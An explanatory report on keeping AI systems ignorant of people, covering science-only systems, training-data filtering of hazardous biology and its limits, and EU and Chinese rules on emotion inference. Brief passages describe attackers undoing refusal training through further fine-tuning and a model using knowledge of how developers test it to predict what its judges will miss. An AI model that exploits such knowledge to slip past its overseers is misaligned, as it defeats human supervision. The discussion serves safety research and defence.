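The best evidence that a science-only machine could be useful comes from narrow systems. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Neither system needs to know what people believe or want.

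People can also learn from such systems, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that learned partly from human games before it improved by playing itself. Its unconventional moves changed how people play Go, and a study published in 2023 found that human players had improved since. A STEM AI might be useful in the same way if scientists could understand its results well enough to build on them.

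More general scientific ability has so far come from a different approach. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others may contain errors. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased model, so it is weaker evidence than Astra about what a system needs to learn from.

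Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects to learn without people, because a program can check a formal proof without any information about what people like. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent models improve by attempting problems in mathematics and programming and receiving a reward when an automatic test shows that they have succeeded. But these models have usually learned from a huge amount of text first, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't show that STEM AI would work. Nor do they prove that human writing is necessary, since no one is known to have spent comparable sums on training a model without it.

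In 2025, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted an "Era of Experience", in which AI systems would learn mostly from the results of their own actions and less from human data. This could look like a route to capable systems that know little about people. Yang and colleagues sort the methods that might lead there into five levels. At the lowest level, people judge each answer. At higher levels, the reward comes from reusable programs or from agreement among the model's own answers, and then models begin to create their own tasks. At the highest level, a system's tasks, rewards and abilities develop together with little further human work.

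Yang and colleagues present this top level as an ideal. They stress that their levels describe who does the work during training, and that a system at any level may still depend on goals, data and tools that came from people. For example, Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, improved at reasoning without a human teacher, using only programming problems it generated itself. But its developers had started with a language model already trained on human text, so the system still contained a great deal of information about people.

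A system that learns from experience can still learn about people. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that learns from measurements such as its user's heart rate and sleep. Even if it never saw a human rating, it would discover which messages got its user out of bed. A system that learned only from simulated molecules wouldn't learn this. Whether a system stays ignorant of people therefore depends on what it interacts with, and removing human raters isn't enough.

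### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

If developers need human writing, they might still remove the most dangerous parts of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models from scratch with and without the relevant documents. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

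Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed and went straight into the training data. A small language model then checked whether the rest really covered the unwanted material. As a result, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% of the main training set.

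The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subject and about as well as before on everything else the team tested. They were also hard to retrain on that subject. Developers usually make a finished model safer by training it to refuse or by disrupting its internal processing of a topic, but an attacker with access to the model can typically undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Filtering is a better defence than refusal here because the attacker has to teach the model the subject, whereas a model trained to refuse may still contain the knowledge.

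But when the team gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety, makes the same point about models that can search online. The team reduced this weakness by also disrupting the model's processing of the topic, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined further training with a helpful passage.

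Filters can also target parts of a document. A whole-document filter must either keep a biology article with two medical sentences or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, while trying to preserve related knowledge of biology. In one version, the filtered tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

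The largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing, and their scores in other subjects barely changed. Filtering worked better as the models got larger. All of these models were tiny by current standards, though, so the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes tested to apply to current models.

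A model can sometimes learn to behave responsibly about a subject it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and did so better than the unfiltered one. But O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or helping with harmful requests.

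### Why people are harder to filter out

Knowledge of people doesn't fit well into either of those groups. Some of it is factual, such as which excuses a busy supervisor will accept, but a model can learn it from novels, complaints, court records and almost anything else that people write. A list of suspicious words for biology can start with "pathogen", but a similar list for psychology would need words as common as "because", "wanted" and "sorry", so it would flag most texts.

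Removing smaller pieces of text wouldn't solve this. In "She said she was fine and closed the door a little too hard", the psychology is in the sentence as a whole, not in any particular word. A filter could delete the whole sentence, but if it deleted every sentence like it, there would be very little English left to learn from.

A model can also learn about people from text that isn't about them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model can infer things about a text's likely author, including their beliefs and goals, and use them to predict the next word. For example, a repair manual shows what its author expects readers to get wrong, and a scientific paper shows which objections its authors are worried about.

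Even technical writing can reveal who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of possible authors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, which had never been public. It also named at least one author of 46% of scientific papers that appeared after its training data ended. The subject of a paper is a strong clue to its author, and recognising someone's style is very different from knowing how to frighten them. Still, a developer who kept only technical text in the training data would leave in information about the people who wrote it.

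A model can also learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose training data was supposed to be English, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. A filter for knowledge of people would miss far more than a few phrases.

Attackers would also find it easier to teach a filtered model about people than about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the cost of good material may be what stops someone from teaching the biology, since one set of such documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Someone teaching a model about people could use existing novels.

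Some narrower targets are more promising, including information about individuals. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew various authors. It identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it claimed to know well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all. Keeping a person's writing out of the training data should therefore make them much harder for a model to recognise. Deleting the writing from the web later doesn't help with models that have already learned from it.

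Developers already remove some personal information from training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive details that could identify someone before training Beam, a language model. This helps protect privacy, but the model keeps its general understanding of people, which was enough for most of the persuasion and deception in recent experiments.

Another narrow target for filtering would be information about how developers test and supervise AI systems. A model uses this information to predict what its judges will miss. It appears in a fairly small, recognisable group of documents, like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues managed to remove. The filtered model would be less help with safety research, which is a smaller version of the drawback Hubinger saw in STEM AI. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a model look up sensitive material only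 when it works with trusted users, and a developer could do the same for safety researchers. But the model might still learn about its supervisors from their feedback during training, which filtering documents would not prevent.

### Rules about use

Governments have mostly taken a different approach, restricting what companies may do with a system's understanding of people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU was concerned that such systems are unreliable, that people express emotions differently across cultures, and that employees and pupils cannot easily refuse.

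The ban stops an employer from scoring call-centre staff on how cheerful they sound, and a school from using cameras to report bored pupils. It also rules out some helpful uses. An online tutor in a school can't use the webcam to notice that a child is getting upset, though it can still react to a run of wrong answers or ask how the child is doing.

A good deal falls outside the ban. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not from the content of written text. An employer's chatbot can therefore still guess from an employee's messages that she is miserable. Nor does the ban apply to the old man's robot, because his kitchen is neither a workplace nor a school. (Other rules may apply there, including the Act's separate ban on some kinds of harmful manipulation.)

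China's rules are closer to his situation. They took effect on July 15, 2026 and apply to services that interact with people in a human-like way. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have prohibited companies from designing these products to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It would also have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and included protections for elderly users, such as a ban on imitating their relatives.

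Such rules could prevent some of the harm a company might deliberately do to a lonely person, while still letting the same model explain tax forms or recognize a polite refusal. But they can also take away agents that people value. In July 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the new rules approached. Someone who relied on one of these agents for company would lose it, even if it had done them no harm.

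Rules about purpose are also harder to enforce than rules about equipment. An inspector can find a camera that rates pupils' moods, but showing that a company designed a chatbot to make people dependent is much harder, because the features that make it pleasant to talk to may also make it hard to give up.

A law also works only on people and companies that can be made to obey it. It gives an employer a reason to switch off emotion recognition, but the model can still recognise emotions, and a fraudster or a system with bad aims of its own could use that ability. A successful filter would protect people even from those who ignore the law. Developers have some evidence that such a filter can work for hazardous biology but none that it can work for a general understanding of people, so for now they have to rely on restricting what a system does with that understanding.
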